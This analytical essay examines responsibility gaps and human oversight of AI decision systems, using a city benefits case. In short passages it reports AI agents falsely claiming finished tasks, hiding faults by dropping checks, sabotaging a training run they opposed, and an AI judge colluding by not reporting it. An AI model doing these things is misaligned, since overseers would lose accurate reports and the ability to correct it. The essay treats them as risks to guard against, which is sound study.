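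An organisation of this kind can be at fault even when none of its members is. Suppose the city's housing team had received several complaints from hostels in the first week, while its IT team knew that two updates had just gone live. Neither team had any reason to contact the other. If the city gave them no way to compare what they knew, it was badly organised, and it seems fair to blame the city for that.

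Erskine argues that current AI systems are not moral agents. To qualify, a system would have to reflect on the code and goals that guide it and revise them for reasons of its own. Treating a machine as if it already qualified leads to what she calls misplaced responsibility. Her examples include the Super aEgis II, a robotic sentry gun that South Korea tested on its border with the North. It can find and track targets alone, but a human operator has to enter a password and authorise the shot. An operator who accepts every target the gun selects may feel that it shares the decision, although only the operator can be responsible for it.

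Holding the institution responsible can hurt its members and the people who depend on it, even though the institution itself can't suffer. For example, a fine on the city might come out of the budget that pays for housing benefit.

Garcia-Godinez agrees that states and companies can be agents, but emphasises that they can act only through proxies whom they authorise. He holds the organisation and its proxy both responsible for what they do together, and neither's responsibility reduces the other's. But the organisation owes compensation for damage only if the proxy stayed within the authority granted. Otherwise the proxy owes it, although the organisation may also be liable for poor supervision. Either can escape blame if it was ignorant through no fault of its own.

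If the city authorised the head to approve systems on its behalf, both would have to explain the thirty refusals, and the city would pay. Neither would deserve blame for an error that nobody could have detected. If her mandate covered only housing benefit and she had approved the system for fraud investigations, she would have to pay instead. That could ruin a salaried official, though Garcia-Godinez allows that an insurer could cover the debt. The software can't be the city's proxy, because a proxy must be an agent that can act intentionally and accept a role.

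The two views disagree less than they first appear to, since both allow the organisation and the individual to be held responsible. But they suggest different priorities for an oversight body. On Garcia-Godinez's view, the body needs a precise written mandate, because the limits of the mandate determine who is responsible. On Erskine's view, it matters more that the organisation can learn. She worries that reliance on AI could weaken this ability, which is part of what makes an institution a moral agent. An oversight body that investigates errors and keeps a record of them would help preserve it.

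Erskine's conditions also apply to the oversight body itself. A standing committee with its own procedures could answer for its advice, but if it has no way to put its decisions into effect, it can't answer for how the benefits office uses the system.

### Too many people to question

By 2024 Kiener had come to think that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. His argument begins with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver dismissed this as bad luck. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

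Kiener concludes that someone is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability. It is less severe than strict liability because a person who shows that they took proper care can avoid blame, though they still owe an answer.

Many people around an AI system meet both conditions. In one of his examples, an engineer designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road is clear, but its sensors sometimes mistake a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they do, and both people must answer for it. Testers, regulators and interface designers may have to answer too. Involving more people doesn't reduce each person's responsibility, because responsibility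 isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them.

The hostel residents could therefore demand explanations from engineers at two firms, several caseworkers and the head of the oversight body. Nobody has the time to question everyone, but picking out one person would be arbitrary and unjust. Someone who volunteers to take responsibility gives others permission to hold her answerable, so they don't treat her unfairly by turning to her first. This also avoids the strongest objection to the earlier theory, that the head's signature had to create responsibility out of nothing.

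An oversight body can therefore be the one place where an applicant goes for an answer, and it can collect explanations from everyone else. It would need the power to demand them, since an engineer at a private firm may not volunteer one.

The theory is less well supported for overseers than for drivers. A driver causes a death by acting, whereas an overseer usually contributes by failing to stop something, and Kiener sets aside the problem of omissions. The head approved the benefits system, so she probably contributed to the refusals, but a member of the body who voted against it may not have.

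Critics can also object that explanations do not replace blame. Kiener answers that people can still be blamed whenever an investigation finds fault, and he asks why anyone would need to blame somebody when it finds none. That is a good question in the hostel case, where everyone took proper care. It has less force in the original benefits case, where people were careless in ways too minor, even taken together, to match the harm they caused.

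### Reasons to leave a gap open

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that machines create responsibility gaps and argues that we should welcome some of them. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral claims conflict and every option leaves one unmet. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Even a doctor who chose as well as possible might feel guilty for years.

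People cope with such choices by pretending there is no conflict, by handing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Handing it over usually just moves the distress to another person. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators to look at traumatic posts so that users don't have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but this helps only if people then stop looking for a human to blame.

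The applicants who were wrongly refused in the hostel case were entitled to the money and a correct answer existed, so the refusals were not tragic choices. Danaher's argument could apply if the city had ten flats and forty homeless families, because any allocation would leave thirty families with a reasonable complaint.

One objection is that someone still chose to use the machine. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers who let a machine allocate healthcare resources are as responsible for the result as if they had made the allocation themselves. Danaher replies by comparing the choice to arbitration. When two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field, their decision to ask is sensible, and it is separate from the arbitrator's decision about how to divide the field. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator to justify the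 ruling, while a machine cannot answer for its decisions.

Danaher also recognises that organisations could abuse his argument by calling an ordinary decision tragic. Before anyone hands a decision over to an AI system, he wants open discussion of whether it really is tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. If unexpected harm follows, a social insurance fund could compensate people without making any individual liable.

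An oversight body could hold that discussion and run the fund, but it might bring back the burden that Danaher wants to remove. Someone has to decide how the machine should weigh a family with a newborn against a man leaving hospital. Once a committee has debated this in public, its members may feel responsible for every family that misses out. Danaher concedes that algorithms can force people to make such trade-offs openly, but suggests that designers could leave the weighing opaque. An oversight body could hardly agree to that, because it would have no way to tell whether a decision was a tragic choice or the result of bias.

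A more sweeping response is to stop using the word "responsibility" for these problems. The word covers duties to explain, blame, liability, obligations and a virtue. It fits a conversation in which one person asks another to justify an action, but an AI system involves many people, and its outputs are not actions that it performs for reasons. On this view, people see a gap only because they treat the software as a sort of agent and then find that it can't be responsible. More specific questions are easier to answer, such as whether the head had a duty to check refusals more than once a month, or whether the software company owes compensation even though it was careful.

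This is sound advice for an oversight body, which could keep a list of who owes what to whom for each system. It is less convincing as an argument that gaps don't exist. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divided responsibility into parts and still found four gaps. Even a precise question about who is to blame can have the answer "nobody", and people may reasonably find that unacceptable.

### Deciding the terms in advance

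Most of these theories concern who should answer for a harm after it has occurred. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which Kiener co-wrote, applies his idea of answerability to what overseers of AI agents do beforehand. These agents plan and carry out long series of actions with little supervision.

Its main example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. The agent would save her no time if she approved each action, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might discover too late that the agent had declined so many of a student's requests that the student no longer had a supervisor.

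The paper recommends that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may do without permission, which considerations it should weigh and when it must refer a matter to her. She later inspects the agent's records, looks for things she forgot to include and revises the agenda. A human still sometimes intervenes during the work, at the points the agenda specifies.

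If the agent then sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, her responsibility depends on whether her agenda protected what her role required her to, such as confidentiality, and whether she inspected the records often enough for the risks involved. The paper argues that her duty to prevent harm consists of setting and maintaining the agenda, so there is no gap between the oversight and the responsibility.

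The organisation that deploys the agent must also appoint a competent overseer, and the developer must supply a system that a person can oversee. Many people are therefore responsible in this case as well.

The approach suits the head of the city's oversight body. She could not have predicted how the two updates would interact, but after the hostel case she could add a rule that pauses refusals whenever unusually many come from one building. This rule would limit many errors without anyone having to predict their cause.

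An overseer might also try to meet her duty with paperwork. The paper calls this "oversight theatre" and holds that writing agendas and keeping logs as a formality does not fulfil the duty at all. Explanations that only machines can read are no use, however many there are. If people cannot genuinely oversee a system, the organisation has a duty to postpone using it. This may rule out much current practice. The paper cites a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't. An overseer who relied on such reports could be engaged in oversight theatre without realising it.

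Excluding theatre by definition protects the theory but does less to protect applicants, because someone still has to distinguish genuine oversight from a good imitation, and the two can produce identical logs. One useful sign is whether inspections change anything, since according to the paper, each round should reveal something the overseer had left out. If an agenda stays the same for two years while the model changes several times, the overseer has probably stopped reading the records.

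An oversight body could look for this sign across a whole organisation, but its own meetings can also end up being held only for show. People outside the body, including those the system affects, therefore need to be able to challenge its work. The paper points out that legible records are not enough for this. The institution also has to recognise these people's right to object and give them the resources to do so.

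## Technical accounts of accountability

After the hostel refusals, the head of the city's oversight body owes thirty people an explanation. Whether she can give one depends largely on choices engineers made months earlier about what the system would record, how readable its model would be and who could stop it. Supporters of the technical account think better design choices would close much of the responsibility gap, because investigators can't question the right people until they know what happened and who could have changed it.

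### Logs, explanations and readable models

| Design feature | Question it answers | In the hostel case |
|---|---|---|
| Log | What happened, and in what order? | The refusals began after two updates |
| Explanation of one output | Which inputs made the difference? | The address record counted against the applicant |
| Interpretable model | How does the model treat every applicant? | Owning a home always lowers the chance of payment |
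| Tracking | Whose reasons did the system follow? | The manager's wish to clear files, perhaps, more than the applicants' need |
| Tracing | Who understood the system well enough to answer for it? | Possibly nobody, since each firm knew only its own update |

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish between records from a system, which show how it ran, and records about it, which show how people commissioned, built and tested it. The head needs both. The log may show that the refusals began the day after the second update, and the test reports may show that each firm tested its update alone. Neither will show why a caseworker accepted a refusal unless someone asked her to write down her reasons.

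A log is also of little use if the people or programs it describes can edit it. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) recommends logs that nobody can alter, and separating the process that proposes an action from those that approve and audit it. In his example, an AI agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation could make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which would hide the fault. Each change might look reasonable alone, so the auditor should examine long sequences of actions for removed checks and expanded permissions. A second AI model may not be an independent auditor. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge declined to report it because it shared the objection.

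Explanation software addresses the narrower problem of presenting a model's behaviour in terms people understand. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) describes how a simpler model can do this by imitating a neural network. But the imitation is only approximate and may use different variables from the original, so an explanation can be clear and still wrong. For important public decisions, Busuioc prefers interpretable models, which people can read directly and which need not be less accurate. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, draws on 137 features, and researchers matched its performance with models that used two or three.

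A readable model would have helped the head find the cause of the hostel refusals sooner, and might have let a caseworker notice that the system was treating a hostel resident as a homeowner. It would not have prevented the refusals if the address records were wrong.

### Meaningful human control

A log can show who pressed the button, but that person may be the wrong one to hold responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed meaningful human control as a philosophical theory in 2018. It is an attempt to design systems so that there is always a suitable person to hold responsible. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) traces the idea to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who based moral responsibility on the link between a person and the mechanism that produces their decisions.

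The theory sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system, including its staff and procedures, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. If the council decided to give homeless applicants priority and the pattern of refusals stayed the same, the system would not be tracking the council's reasons. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design, development or use knows what the system can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible, and be able to meet that responsibility.

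Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the theory to a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator on board, who could have intervened. Tracking widens the inquiry, because the car's behaviour also reflected Uber's plan to test unfinished features on public roads and the state's wish to attract technology companies. Uber and the Arizona authorities therefore owe the victim's family an explanation too.

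A system can respond well to immediate reasons but badly to more distant ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of a car that brakes and merges correctly but does not follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A benefits system could likewise apply the rules to every file and still defeat the purpose of the benefit.

The weak point is the word "relevant", because the system might perfectly track the reasons of a manager who bought it to clear files. *Human-controllable AI* acknowledges that tracking is not neutral between values. Engineers can't measure whose reasons ought to count, so an oversight body that includes benefit claimants would be better placed to decide.

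Tracing is easier to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study that applied both conditions through interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. It suggests similar interviews for teams whose AI agents change software. If colleagues disagree about when a human must approve a change, they lack a shared understanding of who is responsible. The book also recommends checking, before any incident, whether the responsible person has the authority, information, tools and time to intervene. An oversight body could do this in an afternoon by asking the caseworkers, the manager and the software company who can halt refusals.

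*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies drivers using both questionnaires and behavioural measures. In one of the designs it examines, drivers regain control by turning the wheel. Caseworkers have no comparable physical action for taking over a decision, so it is harder to tell when they have really done so.

### Causes and justifications

Critics of the technical account object that explaining what caused a decision does not justify it. Suppose the head can show that the system refused a hostel resident because a record listed the building as a house she owned. The resident now knows why she was refused, but she has no reason to accept that the city was entitled to refuse her. To give her one, somebody has to defend the choices behind the refusal, such as using those records at all.

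ProPublica reported that COMPAS risk scores were biased against black defendants, and the company defended them using another definition of fairness. Busuioc notes that a risk score cannot satisfy both definitions at once. The source code could show which definition the scores met, but not why a court should prefer it. Computer scientists were left to argue about which definition to prefer after courts had begun using the scores.

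Supporters of better records can accept all this. Busuioc holds that responsibility stays with the companies that provide a system and the public bodies that buy and use it, so records are there to help people question those companies and bodies. Once the head knows that the two firms tested their updates separately, she can ask why nobody tested them together. An engineer might offer a justification, which denies that the choice was wrong, or an excuse, which admits that it was wrong but denies that he deserves blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* draws this distinction and adds that people keep their right to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct which factors went into the system's decision. A city without logs would still have to answer the residents and also explain why the logs are missing.

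This reply seems right, but it makes the technical account depend on the institutional one, because someone must have the standing to question the engineer and the power to insist on an answer. DeBardeleben, who mostly proposes engineering controls, concedes that only the surrounding institution can provide accountability.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further and argue that explainable software is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps. In their example, a car company manager who knew the vehicle was unpredictable can be culpable even if nobody explains why it crashed. Before buying explanation software, an oversight body with a small budget should therefore probably secure the minutes, test reports and warnings that show what people knew.

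### Who holds the evidence

Many of those records belong to other organisations. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, November 2026), an analysis of European Union law, argues that the law is getting better at identifying which organisation must explain a decision, though that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so.

When a hiring filter rejects a candidate, a credit score leads a lender to refuse a loan, or a workflow automatically closes a complaint, the decision comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, often under the control of different companies. The customer's software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but it may not log the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, or the settings and thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update and replace the models they host, so a system that passed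 its tests in spring may behave differently in autumn.

In the hostel case, the city has to answer the residents but may hold little more than their applications and the resulting scores. The software company knows which model version was running, and the data firm knows what changed in the address records. Trade secrecy can limit access further. The developer of COMPAS did not disclose its method, so ProPublica compared the scores with defendants' later reoffending. Outsiders can learn a lot this way, but only once the outcomes are known.

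Organisations that keep records may not keep good ones. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically. The most common purpose, which 74% mentioned, was monitoring or improving performance, so many logs are probably more useful to engineers than to an applicant making an appeal. Sixteen per cent said their organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details or inconsistencies. Twenty-three respondents said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

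These figures are rough, because the researchers recruited respondents through an online platform and most had five years' experience or less. Half the respondents also said record-keeping had improved their organisation. Still, an oversight body should not assume that a log is complete just because it exists.

The oversight body has the most influence before the city signs a contract. It can insist that suppliers keep a history of every version and provide it on request, and that copies are stored where the benefits office can't edit them. It could inspect trade secrets in confidence. It should also ask the supplier to reconstruct an old decision as a trial, so that any inability to do so is discovered before the first serious appeal.

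### The Accountability Horizon

Even complete evidence might not be enough to close a responsibility gap. According to a theorem in *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), some combinations of people and AI agents leave responsibility that nobody can fairly bear, whatever oversight the organisation adds.

The paper models an organisation as a network of people and AI agents that influence one another. The theorem applies if the network contains a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In the hospital example, a diagnostic model influences a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model.

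Each AI agent has two relevant scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how much it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two scores for each agent. The lowest product among the agents in such loops, here called A, determines the result.

They then set four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

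1. Attributability: only participants whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one participant must have more than a trivial share.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

If the smallest loop has n members and A is greater than 1 − 1/n, no division satisfies all four axioms. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67.

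In the proof, everyone in the loop depends on an agent they can't fully predict, so each can supposedly foresee the outcome with a probability of at most 1 − A. Some outcomes arise only from the loop, so only its n members can share responsibility for them, and their shares can therefore total at most n × (1 − A). With three members and A at 0.7, that is 3 × 0.3, or 90%, and the remaining 10% belongs to nobody. The first, second and fourth axioms are enough to produce this contradiction, even though the model lets machines bear shares of responsibility, which Sienknecht, for one, would reject.

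Neither of the two worked examples with such a loop initially crosses the threshold. A is 0.175 in the hospital and 0.621 in a system of trading agents. The trading system crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy to 0.7. They also tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated networks, and it held every time. They acknowledge that this checks whether the model is consistent, not whether real organisations resemble it.

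The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian may have had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on that trip, so the second axiom would limit the driver's share of responsibility to 0.1%. The axioms therefore conflict in an ordinary road accident with no AI involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this problem below their threshold only by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 100%.

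The limit on foresight doesn't seem to follow either. People can often predict a common outcome without understanding the agent that causes it. The benefits manager can't say whom the system will wrongly refuse, but he can be almost certain that it will wrongly refuse someone this year. The fourth axiom is also controversial because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided, and Kiener denies that responsibility is fixed in this way.

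An oversight body can change several of the theorem's other conditions. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that boards and audits cannot remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy, because they affect only how people assign responsibility. But a body with real powers can lower the agent's autonomy. Making the agent's beliefs visible to a supervisor lowers epistemic autonomy by definition, and requiring approval for risky actions lowers executive autonomy. A purely advisory body can only recommend these changes.

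The body could also break the loop by having outputs flow only from AI systems to human reviewers, because the theorem does not then apply at any level of autonomy. For instance, the city could stop the model from learning from caseworkers' decisions until the body had reviewed them. Or the city could answer for the outcome as a single institution. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, though the residents would then get the same impersonal answer as under Bovens's corporate approach.

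The oversight body should not respond by adding more people to the loop, because in a real office more signatures would probably make it harder to find anyone who understood the decision. Adding people does help in the model, because a loop of ten has a threshold of 0.9 and more members can take a share.

### What a sample of 200 decisions can find

Even with good records and real powers, an oversight body has to notice errors. Suppose it checks 200 randomly chosen decisions a month and recognises every error it sees. If the system gets 1% of decisions wrong, the chance that all 200 are correct is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the body has about an 87% chance of finding at least one error that month. At an error rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

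The lower rate can still harm a lot of people. If the city decides 20,000 cases a month, it makes 20 wrong decisions every month, and the body would need five or six months on average to find its first error. To have a 95% chance of finding one in any given month, it would have to check about 3,000 decisions. A sample with no errors is not very reassuring either, because even if the true error rate were 1.5%, the body would find nothing about one month in twenty.

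The body can improve its chances by choosing which decisions to sample. If the thirty hostel refusals were among 20,000 decisions, a random sample of 200 would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2,000 of those decisions were refusals and the body drew its 200 from these alone, the chance would rise to more than 95%. But it would then miss mistaken payments, which can leave claimants with debts later.

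Real reviewers also miss errors. If they recognised only half of the errors they reviewed, the 87% would fall to about 63%. Logs with little detail would make errors even harder to recognise.

Repeated samples help if a fault lasts. Twelve monthly samples would give the body about a 91% chance of catching at least one error at the 0.1% rate. But if the supplier changes the model every month, a fault may appear in only one version, and the body has only one sample in which to catch it. Periodic review therefore suits common, lasting faults. To catch rare or short-lived ones, the body needs to receive complaints, appeals and automatic alarms between reviews, and to check the system again whenever it changes.

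## Policy analysis: from individual overseers to institutional review

A city can use complaints and repeated checks to limit the damage from a benefits system, but it must first decide whether to adopt the system at all. Many governments make that decision easier by requiring a person to check the system's output. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this safeguard mostly fails and that agencies should instead have to justify a system publicly before using it.

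### Forty-one policies

Green collected enacted and proposed laws, official guidance, and manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial types of American risk assessment. One type helps judges decide on bail and sentences. The other, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps child welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports of neglect to investigate. He found the documents through searches for recent AI and privacy laws, academic articles, news reports and the websites of the tools' makers and managers. He kept the 41 that discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm.

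He then used inductive coding, drawing his categories from the documents instead of fixing them beforehand. He looked for the main principle of human oversight in each document and found three across the set, shown here from least to most strict.

| Approach | Laws, passed or proposed | Official guidance | Documents on the two tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
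| Emphasise human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The best-known example of the first approach is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Twelve of the laws in this group also let people request human review afterwards. These rules are easy to avoid, because they may no longer apply once a caseworker clicks "accept".

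Under the second approach, staff must be free to overrule the machine. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's choice is likely to have a high impact.

The third approach is meant to rule out token involvement. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three common elements: the overseer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. The caseworker with eight minutes per file and an unexplained score had only the first element, the ability to disagree.

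The counts are less informative than they look. Nine of the twenty laws in the first group are national versions of the GDPR, so they are hardly independent choices. Ten of the fourteen documents in the second group concern tools that Green selected because they were controversial, and only four of the other 31 documents in the survey emphasise discretion. Green also included only documents that discuss human involvement, so the survey can't show how common such rules are among AI policies in general.

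Policy documents also can't show how well oversight works. A rule that lets a caseworker overrule a score doesn't show how often she does so, or whether she is right when she does. Green relies on experiments and court data for that, and most of this evidence suggests that people oversee algorithms badly.

### How a human check protects a bad system

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight cause harm if people can't do the checking. Officials adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected because they believe someone will catch the mistakes. European and British data protection guidance treats constant agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are really automated, so a good overseer must disagree fairly often. Green thinks an agency should improve or abandon a system that needs so much correction.

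This argument is slightly too strong, because a system might be reliable except in a few situations that staff recognise easily, such as an address that every caseworker knows is a hostel. The city would still need evidence that its caseworkers recognise these situations, and Green complains that governments rarely look for such evidence.

One of his main examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could consult COMPAS scores when sentencing defendants. The court was worried about errors, bias and the defendant's right to a fair process. It allowed the scores as long as judges used their own discretion, and it required the scores to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the scores.

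Green sees a contradiction here. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may only support sentences that judges would pass anyway. The contradiction is perhaps less complete than he suggests, since a court can find that a score made no difference to one defendant without forbidding scores from ever making a difference. But the ruling still depends on judges knowing how much a score influenced them, which they probably don't. It also makes the judge responsible for the sentence but nobody responsible for bringing COMPAS into the courtroom.

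The second harm is that blame moves down to whoever operates the system. In the first known case of its kind in the United States, Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but insisted that facial recognition had not failed in this case. The chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had since faced discipline.

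At that rate, only about one match in 25 is correct. Such a tool might produce useful leads if officers thoroughly checked every match, so the chief's defence isn't absurd. The officers could have investigated better, but the chief and the companies knew, or should have known, how much depended on that checking, and they chose to use the system anyway. Green holds them mainly responsible. He thinks only a ban would solve the problem, because a more accurate system would still let the police watch the city's Black residents.

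Strictly speaking, the Detroit case had no responsibility gap, because several people were at fault. But only those closest to the arrest faced consequences. The people who promote a system can also play down its role when it is criticized. For instance, the Austrian employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected.

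Some financial regulators also doubt that individual review is enough. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important than individual review. A bank could probably satisfy them by making a senior manager answer to the regulator, but Green wants public agencies to go further.

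### Written justification and public approval

In the first stage of Green's proposal, an agency must justify using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions by writing a report that answers two questions.

The first question is whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses cross a "red line" and remain wrong however accurate the system is. Green's possible examples include predictive policing and facial recognition. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Officials need discretion when they must balance conflicting aims in cases that are hard to classify in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The higher the stakes, the stricter the tests should be.

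| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether to investigate a family after a report of neglect takes a lot of discretion. A social worker has to weigh the danger to the child against the harm of an unnecessary investigation, and two similar reports may call for different responses. If the county's risk tool is secret or poorly tested, she should decide without it. Even if it is accurate, she should see its score only if research shows that social workers decide better with it. The Allegheny tool predicts whether the authorities will remove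 a child from home within two years, which is not quite the same as whether the child is in danger, so accurate predictions alone would not justify showing her the score.

Calculating someone's housing benefit from rent, income and household size needs very little discretion if the law provides a formula. Software that has passed its tests should do the calculation, and a caseworker who adjusted the results by instinct would probably make them worse. If the software fails its tests, people should calculate the amounts until someone fixes it. Even a simple calculation can go badly wrong, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme miscalculated welfare debts.

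The table is most useful for these clear cases, and Green describes its cells as the ends of two scales. Much depends on who judges whether a decision needs discretion. In the hostel case, whether an applicant owned a home probably looked like a simple fact that software could look up. An agency that wants to automate a decision has a reason to call it simple, so somebody else should check that description.

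The second question is how people will work with the algorithm. Unless the system will run alone, the agency needs evidence that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests testing it before any real use, first on members of the public, who are cheap to recruit online, and then on practitioners. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the system once it is in use, for instance by checking whether staff overrule it more often for one racial group than another.

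In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report to the City Council on how they would use and govern a surveillance technology and what effects it would have. The council discusses the report at a public meeting, then approves or rejects the proposal. State and federal agencies could use the existing procedure for American regulations, in which an agency announces a proposal, accepts comments and explains how the final rule takes account of them.

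Institutional review would make an agency's leaders accountable to the council or the public. The Detroit police chief would have had to defend a 96% error rate before the department used the system, which would have made it hard for him to present the arrest as a detective's mistake afterwards.

When Green wrote, no policy in his survey required tests of people and algorithms working together before use, and none required public approval. The survey therefore identifies a missing safeguard but can't show that the safeguard works. Cambridge's ordinance shows that a city can adopt such a procedure, though Green gives no evidence that it led to better decisions.

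### Distrusting the reviewers

Green moves the burden of oversight from caseworkers to the people who review whole systems, but reviewers are fallible too. Laux (2023) starts from that assumption in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argues that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers protect citizens against incompetent or corrupt officials.

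Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect, such as a caseworker or a doctor, from those who can only correct it later, such as an auditor or an appeals panel. Both may lack competence, and both may have bad incentives. He proposes six principles to guard against these failings:

1. Justification: an institution shows, with tests where possible, that its overseers can do their job.
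2. Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on one client.
3. Collective decisions: several people decide together, so that one corrupt or biased member can't settle the matter.
4. Limited competence of institutions: no overseer holds all the power, and others are able to challenge it.
5. Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal, complain or sue when oversight fails.
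6. Transparency: the public can find out whether real people oversee the system, how they do it and how well.

By these standards, the city's oversight body depends too heavily on its head, who has to explain why her own checks missed the error. A second reviewer, a fixed term and an outside appeals panel would each make it harder for her to hide a mistake or miss one by accident.

The principles can conflict. Rotation may remove an auditor just as she starts to understand the system. Groups can pool what their members know, but they can also amplify shared errors. Laux expects all the principles that apply to a given overseer to improve incentives, but he is much less certain about their effect on competence. He draws these predictions from democratic theory and has not tested them on an AI system.

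He supports Green's demand for evidence but warns that a test can more easily show whether overseers prevent injuries than whether they prevent unfairness. Everyone agrees that injuries are bad, but people must first agree on what fairness requires, and the dispute over COMPAS showed how long that can take. An agency's report could make a disputed choice between definitions look like a measurement.

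### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies far more on individual overseers than Green or Laux would like. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers (developers) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, but being aware of this bias does not ensure that they avoid it.

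The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker with eight minutes per file arguably lacks the "necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and alert the authorities. They must tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for an applicant who appeals late.

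Some writers read Article 14 as binding only on developers. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that the two articles work only together, because a deployer can't control a system that the developer made uncontrollable, and a stop button is useless if nobody watches the system. Laux also treats oversight as a shared duty. Constantino accepts that it is too early to know how the duties will apply in practice. The gap in active responsibility could stay open until a court decides.

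Neither article requires evidence that the overseers catch errors, or public approval before a system is used. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources, so a city could meet its duties by setting up an oversight body or just by assigning a few caseworkers.

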